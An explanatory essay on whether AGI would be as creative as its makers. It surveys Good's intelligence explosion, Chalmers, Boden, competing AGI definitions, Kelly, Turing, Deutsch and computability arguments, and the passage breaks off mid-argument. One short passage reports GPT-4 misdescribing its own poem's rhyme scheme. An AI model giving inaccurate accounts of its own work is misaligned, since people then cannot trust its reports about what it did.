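# Does human-level intelligence bring creativity, and would AGI be as creative as the people who build it?

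## What is being asked, and in what terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level intelligence across domains, unlike a system that excels only at chess or translation. Creativity is the ability to produce ideas or works that are both new and valuable. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden points out in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people regard as the birth of AI research, already listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims.

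One argument for expecting any AGI to be creative is that people created AI and an AGI is as intelligent as people, so it could create what people create, including better AI.

### Why the inference matters

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected more than competent engineering from ultraintelligent machines. They would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess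 what principles they will devise?"

If human-level intelligence brings creativity, AGI will take over invention, including AI research. Otherwise, progress in AI will still depend on human ideas, however capable machines become at everything else.

Good defines his machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Machine design is one of those activities, so the machine is inventive by definition, and the only thing left to dispute is whether it can exist. An AGI is only level with people, most of whom cannot design an AI system, so its definition does not guarantee the same inventiveness. *All quotes from Irving John Good*, a page on the quotation site organism.earth, attributes to him the remark that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation while "man has the advantage in imagination". If he wrote that about the computers of his day,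 his argument starts from a machine that has already caught up with people in imagination, which is the point in dispute here.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out what the argument needs. He writes AI₁ for the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ for its creator, and δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. The chain continues only if each machine can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have built. That step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

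The thesis could fail for three reasons. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and the total gain levels off at about a fifth. Or intelligence may not correlate well with design capacity, in which case more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Anyone who doubts that an AGI would be creative is making the third objection. They can grant that machines will remember, calculate and reason better than their makers, and still deny that machines will come up with ideas as their makers do.

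Chalmers thinks the argument can survive the objection. He restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that we care about and that increases with G. In this version, creativity matters only to the extent that G depends on it. If patient trial and measurement were enough to improve AI systems, an explosion could happen among machines that nobody would call creative. So a negative answer about creativity would weaken Good's conclusion but not refute it.

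### Human-level intelligence

Human-level intelligence is the ability to do or learn the cognitive tasks people can, at about their level. Because this definition includes learning, a system might qualify before it can do AI research, provided it could learn to. Likewise, a newborn cannot design anything, and neither can most adults without years of study.

Researchers and companies define AGI in competing ways, and none of their definitions makes the phrase "their level" precise. Chalmers counts a machine as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and reserves the label AI+ for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The range between those two thresholds is enormous and presumably includes almost everyone who has ever contributed to AI. A machine that only just counts as human-level would therefore still be some way from matching the people who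 build such machines.

### Creativity

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires both novelty and value. Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since any random string of letters is likely to be new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) surveys philosophers who would amend this definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would drop value. They argue that an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly may still be creative, though it is no good even as torture. Boden would also require a creative idea to be surprising, and Maria Kronfeldner would require that its author neither copied it nor wholly foresaw it. The condition against copying matters for machines because a system trained on a large body of text can look inventive by repeating parts of it.

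Several philosophers also hold that only an agent can be creative, and some of them require that agent to have conscious intentions. Berys Gaut, the foremost defender of the agency condition, imagines someone who knocks over a set of paints in a studio and by luck produces a beautiful and original canvas. We would not call that person creative. If this example shows that creativity requires conscious intention, a machine without consciousness cannot be creative, whatever it produces.

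Pearson, Dennis and Cheong draw a different lesson in *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They propose that when we call someone creative, we infer an ability, meaning an internal organisation that would produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. Intentions are good evidence of this ability, especially in people, but they are not the only evidence, and they are not necessary. On this account, the person who spilled the paint is uncreative because one lucky accident gives no reason to expect another good canvas. As part of their case, they show that use of the phrase "creative AI" rose sharply in books and news up to 2022. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because a sentence denying that AI can be creative can contain the same phrase.

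The ability reading is the one that fits the question. Good's argument depends on machines coming up with better designs, and whether a design works has nothing to do with what it was like, if anything, to think of it. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, by behaviour and behavioural dispositions alone.

Boden drew two distinctions that help clarify claims about machine creativity. The first concerns how new an idea is. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to her, so Boden calls it psychologically creative. Similarly, Newton's calculus was new to Newton even if Leibniz got there before him. Boden calls an idea historically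 creative only if nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, because it was new to its author, and Boden thinks psychology should concentrate on psychological creativity. Good's argument needs historical creativity, because a machine that independently reinvents last year's best design is psychologically creative but does not advance AI.

Her other distinction concerns how the idea comes about:

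- *Combining* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A newspaper cartoonist draws Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for keeping newts, with a newt's crest and tail. William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- *Exploring* searches within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Street artists in Leicester Square turn out new portraits every day in a style they already have. A chemist identifies another possible molecule of a known type.
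- *Transforming* changes the rules of the space itself, so that people can now think what they could not have thought before. Someone who lets blank verse into the limerick has made a small change of this sort. Friedrich von Kekulé made a large one when he proposed that benzene is a ring, at a time when chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms.

Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Boden estimates that exploring makes up the vast majority of what even historically creative artists and scientists do, though people tend to think of transforming when they say that machines cannot be creative. She says that Crick and Watson, for example, spent most of their time exploring a space they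 had opened in a rare moment of transformation.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"An AGI would be creative" can express at least three claims, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

The *entailment* claim is that anything with human-level intelligence is creative by definition, much as any triangle has three sides. The dispute over this claim is about what the words mean. A critic can therefore refute it by coherently describing a system that can do or learn the cognitive tasks people can but never has a new and valuable idea, even if no such system exists. A long record of creative AI systems could not establish the claim, because their creativity might come from something other than their intelligence.

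The *association* claim is that intelligence and creativity are in fact correlated, so that a system with more of one usually has more of the other. A single brilliant but unoriginal person or AI system would not refute it. That would take a population, of people or of machines, in which the two vary independently. Evidence about people is of limited use in judging the claim for machines, since Chalmers warns that a measure of intelligence that correlates well with some capacity among humans may not do so among artificial systems. But he adds that the correlation need not hold for every kind of machine, because one kind in which it holds is enough to start a chain of increasingly intelligent systems. Showing that intelligence and creativity are uncorrelated in today's systems would therefore not show that they are uncorrelated in all possible ones.

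The *parity* claim is that a particular AGI would be as creative as the people who made it. A direct comparison could refute it, if the machine and its makers worked on the same open problems with comparable time and information, and judges who didn't know whose work they were rating consistently rated the machine's lower. Parity neither follows from entailment nor depends on it. A system can be creative and still be much less so than Alan Turing. And even if a philosopher proved that intelligence without creativity is conceivable, the next system might still be more inventive than its developers.

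### Who the makers are

Whether AGI would be as creative as the people who build it also depends on who those people are. The comparison could be with the typical engineer at the company that trained it, who mostly uses methods other people devised. It could be with the best researcher in the field, who has changed how everyone else works. Or it could be with the field as a whole, where thousands of people pursue different hunches and criticise one another's results.

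The short argument at the start switches between these. "People created AI" is true only of the field, because no individual did it. Even Good's paper, which predicted the last human invention, built on someone else's idea by proposing a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. But "An AGI is as intelligent as people" usually compares the machine with one person. If "people" means the same thing in both statements, the argument concludes either that an AGI could do what one person does, which falls well short of creating AI, or that an AGI equals a whole research community, which nobody has put into the definition.

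The opposite mistake is to set the bar at genius. Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, used to warn against "the superhuman human fallacy", declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence. Boden repeats the warning and observes that most of us cannot match them either. A system that never produces anything like Kekulé's benzene ring may still be as creative as nearly everyone who worked on it.

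A program can outdo its programmer, contrary to an old idea that this is impossible. Harold Cohen, the painter who wrote the drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and said that it used colour schemes he would not have had the courage to use. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him. These cases are weak evidence about AGI, because each program surpassed one person at one skill, within a framework that person had supplied.

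### How current systems are made

Most current argument about AGI concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with often many billions of adjustable values. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the values so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula does not reward novelty, because the target is always something that somebody has already written. The model can still produce new sentences, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and the resulting sequence may not occur anywhere in the training text.

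Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm shifts the network's values so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Some scores reflect the preferences of human raters, so training reinforces what the raters like. Others come from a verifier, an automatic check of whether an answer is right or how good it is, such as a set of tests that a computer program must pass. Training with a verifier can reinforce a solution that no person has written down.

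An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Software carries out the model's requests to search the web, run code or edit files, and adds the results to the text the model processes next. An agent can therefore try something, see it fail and try something else. In most current systems the model's weights stay fixed during this work, so the agent can use what it finds out only while it can reread the text or files that record it.

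Boden's notion of personal novelty is awkward to apply to machines built this way. The girl's remark about sleep and knitting counts as creative because she had never read *Macbeth*. A language model that produces the same image was almost certainly trained on the play, probably on many copies of it. When the idea is less famous, it is often hard even for the developers to find out whether the model is repeating its training text.

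## Whether the idea of human-level intelligence already includes creativity

Some definitions of intelligence imply that anything with human-level intelligence is creative, and others don't. Good's definition does, because having new ideas is one of the intellectual activities at which his machine surpasses everyone. A definition that requires only the intelligence of an ordinary person guarantees only an ordinary person's creativity, which is enough to stop a door rattling but rarely enough to find a new way to train a neural network.

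Chalmers judges intelligence by what a system does or is disposed to do. A machine with all of a person's dispositions would be disposed to produce new ideas too, so it would trivially be creative. But "at least as intelligent as an average human" compares overall levels, and two systems can reach the same level with different strengths. A machine might make up for poor ideas with an excellent memory, for example. Chalmers allows for this by treating the link between intelligence and design ability as an assumption that could fail.

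### Goals, skills and paid work

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that does not mention people at all. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including situations that nobody could wholly anticipate. They then turned this into a formula, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains:

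Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is bounded. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight in the sum.

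The formula does not reward novelty as such. But an agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so to score highly it must find plans that nobody gave it. Plans that work are valuable and new to the agent, so a high score implies some psychological creativity. It implies much less about the ability to invent things. The weights add up to a finite total, so the combined weight of all environments above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. An agent could presumably fail in every environment as complicated as a research laboratory and lose almost none of its score. Nobody can calculate the score of a real agent, so the scale also has no human level to compare a machine with.

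In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence by performance alone and reject any clause about limited resources as either superfluous or wrong. Pei Wang's definition, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), by contrast describes intelligence as adapting to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines it as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, presents a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The rule may be new to the solver, but the puzzle's designer had it in mind beforehand. A system could therefore be as efficient as a person at these puzzles and never have an idea that is new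 to anyone else. Learning quickly may well help a machine to become creative, but Chollet's definition does not guarantee that it will.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Inventors, researchers and composers do a small share of the world's paid work, so a machine could outperform people at "most" work without outperforming these groups at any of theirs. Defining AGI by profit would guarantee even less creativity. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered counting an AI as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit, and objects that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

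### How much originality a well-educated adult needs

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the sixteen broad abilities in psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the model, which range from fluid reasoning to smell but do not include creativity.

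The model's closest match to creativity is a group of narrow abilities under long-term storage and retrieval. One is ideational fluency, the ability to produce many ideas quickly. *A New Course on Creativity in an Engineering Program* (2014) connects all thirteen narrow abilities in this group with phases of creative behaviour. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, also credit the broad abilities of fluid reasoning, which people use to generate and evaluate ideas, and knowledge, which gives them the material. The model therefore includes several ingredients of creativity but doesn't list creativity as a separate ability.

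The test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose gives each of ten abilities 10% of the score. One of them is retrieval, where fluency makes up 6 of the 10 points, one for each of six kinds. The sample tasks are to list uses for a pencil, ways of calling someone irrational, ways to get a reluctant child to school and English palindromes, to name the objects in a slideshow, and to sketch paths across a lattice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe all six kinds as producing ideas, words, names or drawings rapidly. Even if we treat fluency as a sign of originality, recalling palindromes and naming objects are hardly creative, so originality counts for less than 6% of the score. Other parts of the test sound more creative than they are. The description of auditory ability mentions working creatively with sound, but the sample tasks are to repeat a rhythm, say which note is higher and spot a musical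 anomaly. The sample writing task is a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise.

Fluency is required despite its low weight, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI, but the requirement is easy to meet. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27% overall but already had 4 of the 6 points for fluency. GPT-5 scored 57% overall in 2025 and got the same 4 points. GPT-4 probably lost the other two on the slideshow and the sketching, since it could neither see nor draw. If so, it had already met the whole requirement for fluency with words and ideas, which is the closest this test comes to requiring originality.

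Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that an AGI, as they define it, could do what its makers do. They use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development and create markedly better systems without human input, and they say such types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. This makes sense, since they compare AGI with a well-educated adult, not an AI researcher.

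Results from current models also suggest that a test of knowledge and reasoning is a poor substitute for a test of creativity. Beaty and colleagues evaluated 83 language models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six domains, including humour, storytelling and science. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the domains. It correlated with general knowledge and reasoning but was separable from both. Prompting a model to be creative raised its scores far more than turning on its reasoning did.

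### Putting creativity into the definition

Some authors mention creativity explicitly. The physicist David Deutsch treats it as the defining feature of AGI. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego give it a smaller role in a Comment for *Nature*, which Erika Johnson summarises for the university. They describe three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The middle, "expert" tier includes competent creative reasoning and gold-medal results in olympiads. The "superhuman" tier, which few people reach, includes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. On this basis, they argue that current language models are already AGI.

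Zarkadakis (2026) requires much more of an AGI in *General Artificial Intelligence needs Consciousness*. It would have to set its own goals and be an explorer, inventor, scientist and artist "at least on a par with the best of us". It would also have to discover something significant out of curiosity, such as a new scientific theory. Hardly any human being has human-level intelligence by this standard, and setting the standard so high is the mistake Papert warned against.

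Moruzzi (2020), in *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence*, tries to take a position in between. She holds that creativity is a necessary part of general intelligence, but that the ingredients of general intelligence may not suffice for creativity. Taken literally, these claims are inconsistent, because if general intelligence requires creativity, then anything generally intelligent is creative. They are consistent only if "creative" changes its meaning between them, and it seems to. When Moruzzi explains the second claim, she says that general intelligence would not be enough to make people *accept* that an AI could be creative, so a machine could have the ability without people recognizing it.

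The table lists what each definition guarantees, first for ideas new to the machine and then for ideas new to history. Only ideas new to history would advance AI research.

| Definition | Ideas new to the machine | Ideas new to history |
|---|---|---|
| Good's, surpassing everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Good's, lowered to an ordinary person | Yes | As rarely as ordinary people have them |
| Chalmers's average human | Only if an equal level means equal strengths | No |
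| Legg and Hutter's goal achievement | Yes, where reward depends on them | No |
| Chollet's efficient learning | Yes, as solutions to unfamiliar tasks | No |
| Most economically valuable work | Probably, since ordinary jobs require some | No |
| $100 billion in profit | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | Yes, at the level of listing uses for a pencil | No |
| Chen and colleagues' expert tier | Yes | No |
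| Zarkadakis's explorer and inventor | Yes | Yes |

Only the two strictest definitions of AGI therefore imply that it will invent better AI. But those definitions make it much harder to show that AGI is coming, because a system doesn't count as AGI until it can invent. Under all the other definitions, the claim that AGI will invent better AI needs evidence.

### Kelly on changing the standards

Some philosophers think that even a machine that passed the strictest of these behavioural tests would not be creative. Sean Kelly argues this in *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). He thinks that the most radical creativity changes what a community counts as good. His main example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who rejected conventional tonality and so changed what people understand music to be. An average composer working faster would not have achieved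 this. According to Kelly, listeners accepted Schoenberg's innovation because they could see in it a vision of what the world should be, and this vision suited the modernism of early twentieth-century Vienna. Schoenberg need not have consciously intended this, but people had to be able to interpret his music that way. Kelly denies that we could interpret a machine's music that way, because we cannot accept a piece as the expression of a vision for human good if we know that it results from an arbitrary act or an algorithm.

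Kelly concedes that we could easily make a program that modifies its own rules of composition and produces music as different from what we now consider good as Schoenberg's was in his day. He also allows that people may come to attribute creativity to machines, though he thinks they would be denigrating themselves if they did. So his argument is about how we should regard radically new work by machines, and it gives no reason to expect that they will fail to produce it.

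Kelly's argument is weakest where it infers that a machine's output is accidental because an algorithm produced it. Kelly compares the machine to a monkey that happens to type out *Othello*, but the monkey could not do it again. Langland-Hassan offers a better comparison in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, and this is no accident even though the guitar has no intentions. Training tunes a network in a similar way, just as genes and experience tune a songwriter. This answers the charge of luck, but it does not show that a network has a vision of human good. Kelly could reply that a guitar has none either, and he himself compares AI to Miles Davis's trumpet.

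Kelly accepts that AlphaGo, a program that outplays the best human Go players, is creative in an important sense, but he calls Go a "toy domain" because a strategy is good if and only if it wins. Winning is the ultimate standard, but Go players also have working standards, such as which opening moves are sound, and AlphaGo taught experts that some openings they had dismissed could win. Much of science and engineering is similar. Everyone agrees that a bridge must stand, and the creative work is changing people's minds about how to build it. AI design seems more like building bridges than like composing as Schoenberg did. Kelly's point still has some force for AI design because, as he says, objective criteria help only once somebody has specified the problem fairly well.

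### Kelly's dilemma about proofs

Kelly argues that a machine could not massively surpass us in creativity even in mathematics, where the validity of a proof does not depend on who found it. He considers a machine that resolves an important open problem. If experts can follow the proof, people might consider the machine a creative mathematician, but it has not massively surpassed us, because we understand what it did. If even the best mathematicians cannot follow the proof, then in his view it does not count as one, because proving something means proving it *to* someone.

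The problem with the first half is that understanding a discovery is often much easier than making it. You can check in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes longer. For the product of two thousand-digit primes, an ordinary computer can check the factors at once, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. Likewise, students learn calculus every year without being as creative as Newton.

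Kelly's own examples weaken his argument. He names Srinivasa Ramanujan, Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck as geniuses who reshaped mathematics, in part by convincing other mathematicians that their innovations mattered. Those mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, but nobody infers that they were as creative as Noether. If a discovery could be no more creative than the people who later understand it, no human could have been far ahead of their field either.

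If people can understand an idea, that does limit how alien it can be, and perhaps Kelly means only that a machine cannot surpass us by having ideas we could never understand. But a machine that every week produced mathematics equal to Noether's life's work, all of it intelligible to us, would far surpass human mathematicians by any ordinary standard.

The second half of the dilemma depends on an ambiguity in "understand", since someone can know that every step of a proof is valid without grasping why the theorem is true. Kelly discusses the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked thousands of types of map, far too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting the proof means trusting a computation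 that may contain errors. Proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof against explicit logical rules, largely meet this objection, because people then have to trust only the checker. A proof could pass such a check and still be too long or too strange for anyone to grasp. Kelly would deny that it was a proof, and his concern is real, since mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, not only that it is. But refusing to call it a proof would not make the theorem false or prevent anyone from using it.

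The dilemma hardly matters for Good's argument, because an AI system can outperform its predecessor whether or not anyone understands it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have already built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

### Consciousness

Zarkadakis argues that a machine needs consciousness to be creative. In his view, people became explorers and inventors because consciousness let them doubt their senses and suspect a hidden reality, often after dreams or religious experiences. He adds that human creativity depends on random processes in the brain, which a computer can emulate but not reproduce, and that computers get stuck in loops that brains can escape.

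The historical part shows at most that creativity and consciousness occur together in people, not that one is impossible without the other. The argument about randomness conflicts with Zarkadakis's own claim that randomness is not a physical thing or process, only a mathematical way to quantify our ignorance. If so, it can hardly be something that brains have and computers lack. On loops, he appeals to Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But the proof doesn't imply that people can determine this, and a simple time limit gets a computer out of a loop.

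Langland-Hassan replies to such arguments by citing songwriters. Paul Simon tries not to think consciously about what a song should say, and Neil Young stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking. This is good evidence that some creative steps happen outside awareness, but weaker evidence that a being with no awareness could take them, because both are conscious people who can hear the result and decide whether to keep it. Neither side has shown what, if anything, consciousness contributes to the ideas themselves.

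### What a machine makes and how it makes it

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate two meanings of creativity, which Franceschelli and Musolesi call functionalist and ontological in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. In the functionalist sense, a product is creative if it is new, valuable and surprising, however it came about. Ontological creativity also depends on the process, the person and the surroundings. They think AI agents already have functionalist creativity, though not in its most transformative form. On the ontological side, they find that agents have no intrinsic interest in a task, that experience leaves no lasting trace in the language model, and that agents have no intentions or personality. They conclude that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that *being* creative also takes sentience, at least on stricter definitions.

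The line between outputs and processes is less clear than this suggests, because some of the missing features would affect outputs too. A scientist who forgot every experiment overnight would make fewer discoveries, whatever their inner life was like. Someone with no interests of their own depends on other people to choose good problems. Hendrycks and colleagues include lasting memory in their definition of AGI. Long-term memory storage makes up 10% of their score, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got zero for it. An AGI by their definition would have lasting memory. Consciousness is different, since nobody has identified a new and valuable idea that a machine could not produce without it.

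So for forecasting what machines will produce, the relevant sense is creativity of outputs, and the process matters only if it changes the outputs. Whether a machine deserves praise or counts as an author is a separate question. Langland-Hassan quotes the philosophers Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul, who say that "creative" is a term of praise and that we do not praise what an agent does by accident. On their view, a machine without intentions would deserve no credit for designing a better machine, even though the better machine would still work.

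An AI model's account of how it produced a work may be unreliable evidence of authorship. After GPT-4 wrote a poem for Langland-Hassan, its explanation cited an ABAB rhyme scheme chosen for balance and unity, but the poem rhymes AABB.

In the arts, the two senses are harder to keep apart, because a work can change what people value only if they take it seriously. Moruzzi reports a 2019 survey of 203 people, many of them academics or students. More than half said that AI could be creative, but 90.1% would rather buy a painting by a human than one by an AI, and 93.1% said the same about music albums. Quality may explain part of this preference, since the systems of 2019 were primitive by current standards. When participants did not know which works came from an AI, 40.9% called the human painting creative and 28.6% the AI's. But if the preference persists as the works improve, machines could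 compose music as radical as Schoenberg's and still not change what people think music is. A better method for training AI systems does not depend on people's attitudes in the same way.

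## Whether a general learner could learn to be as creative as people

Many definitions of AGI require the ability to learn, though most require little originality. If people become creative partly by learning, a machine that learns as well as they do might become creative too.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The oldest objection comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do.

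In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave two replies. The first was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He expected critics to say that the surprise was his own doing and reflected no credit on the machine. His second reply was that people underrated machines because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Nobody does, so working out consequences can produce something new even to the person who wrote the program.

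Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace was not talking about surprise. An unrecognised artist may originate something without surprising anyone, and someone who only follows instructions may still astonish an audience. An example in Turing's own paper supports this objection. He had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and although he defied anyone to predict its replies, nobody would call them creative.

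In a 1951 broadcast that Delacroix quotes, Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if it did something *interesting* that we had not anticipated. This is close to the standard definition of creativity because it requires value as well as novelty. Delacroix also requires that other people take up what is originated and that its author have creative autonomy, the ability to question and change given rules. A pupil who has mastered long division has only operational autonomy.

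Requiring that others take up a creative work confuses the ability to create it with how it is received. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance for over thirty years before rediscovering it in 1900, but it was original all along. Creative autonomy, which resembles Boden's transformational creativity, is a more serious requirement, because a machine that could never question its makers' assumptions about how to build AI could not fully replace them.

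Turing's second reply is more relevant here. He estimated that programming an adult mind by hand might take sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. An adult's mind, he wrote, results from its initial state, its education and its other experience, and he hoped that the initial state was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The teacher of such a machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it, which makes it odd to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

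Turing argued that a machine could change its own rules without paradox, because its rules for learning would stay fixed while it acquired and discarded lesser ones. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that this would work.

### Deutsch on universality

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, David Deutsch (2019) agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising their guesses. A child who copies someone making a fire has to guess what each action is for, and most first guesses are wrong. Deutsch argues that scientists make discoveries by the same process, and that any thinking machine would have to use it too.

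Deutsch adds that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. So a human brain can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory, and technology can supply both. He uses this to argue that AGIs would not be to us as we are to insects. The same argument implies that an AGI can think anything a person can.

Universality by itself shows very little. *Book review the beginning of infinity*, an essay on one of Deutsch's books, gives the example of a Game Boy, which can be hacked to run any program but doesn't write poetry. A computer that could run a program for discovering relativity may never find that program. The argument therefore depends mostly on the ability to create explanations, which Deutsch includes in what he means by AGI. If a system is AGI only in a weaker sense, we need some other reason to expect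 it to have that ability.

Deutsch thinks that children could not learn language without creative guesswork. If so, perhaps any machine that learns as well as a child also guesses creatively. Language models make this less convincing. They learned language through repeated small adjustments that improved their predictions of text. If those adjustments count as conjecture and criticism, creativity in this sense is already common among machines and may not be very significant. If they don't, a machine can learn a language without being creative. Deutsch could reply that models need so much text because they lack a child's ability to guess, but his general argument does not establish that claim about how models learn.

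### The argument in premises

Turing's proposal suggests a simple argument that does not depend on Deutsch's theory of knowledge:

1. People's creativity comes from their brains plus their experience.
2. An AGI learns from experience as well as people do.
3. It gets experience equivalent to theirs.
4. So it can become as creative as they are.

The conclusion is worded as "can become" because even a machine with all the necessary abilities would have to be educated first. There is also a gap between the first two premises, because the second covers only the ability to learn, and a brain also has an initial state.

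Even leaving aside the claim that creativity requires consciousness, the argument could fail in several ways.

### Creativity might not be computable

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds can do things no computer can. For any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas argued that people can see that the statement is true, so no machine that follows such rules is equivalent to a human mind. Penrose also proposed that understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. If he is right and creativity depends on those processes too, no digital machine can satisfy the second premise.

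The usual reply is that we can see that Gödel's statement is true only if we know that the rules are consistent, and we don't know that for a set of rules as complicated as a brain. Turing had already answered an earlier version of the objection by pointing out that nobody had shown human intellect to be free of the same limits. A theorem by the logician William Reinhardt makes the reply more precise. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) explains that an idealised machine cannot know both its own program and that everything it knows is true. A mathematician could therefore be a machine that doesn't know its own program.

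Deutsch gives a different reply, based on physics, in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School. He argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle emulate, in as much detail as we like, anything the laws of physics require objects to do. Penrose would say that we don't yet know all the relevant laws.

No list of brilliant theorems could prove Lucas and Penrose right, because someone could write a program to print any finite list. Physicists or neuroscientists would have to discover a process that contributes to thinking and that no computer can simulate accurately enough to reproduce its contribution.

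### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could reproduce it in principle, but they claim to prove that machine learning cannot feasibly do so.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data come from a distribution D and consist of pairs, each containing a situation s and something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

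Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The formula requires A to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. The margin ε(n) can be tiny if it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer needs to succeed only with a probability that meets the same condition.

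The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that, under standard assumptions in the field, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a feasible time.

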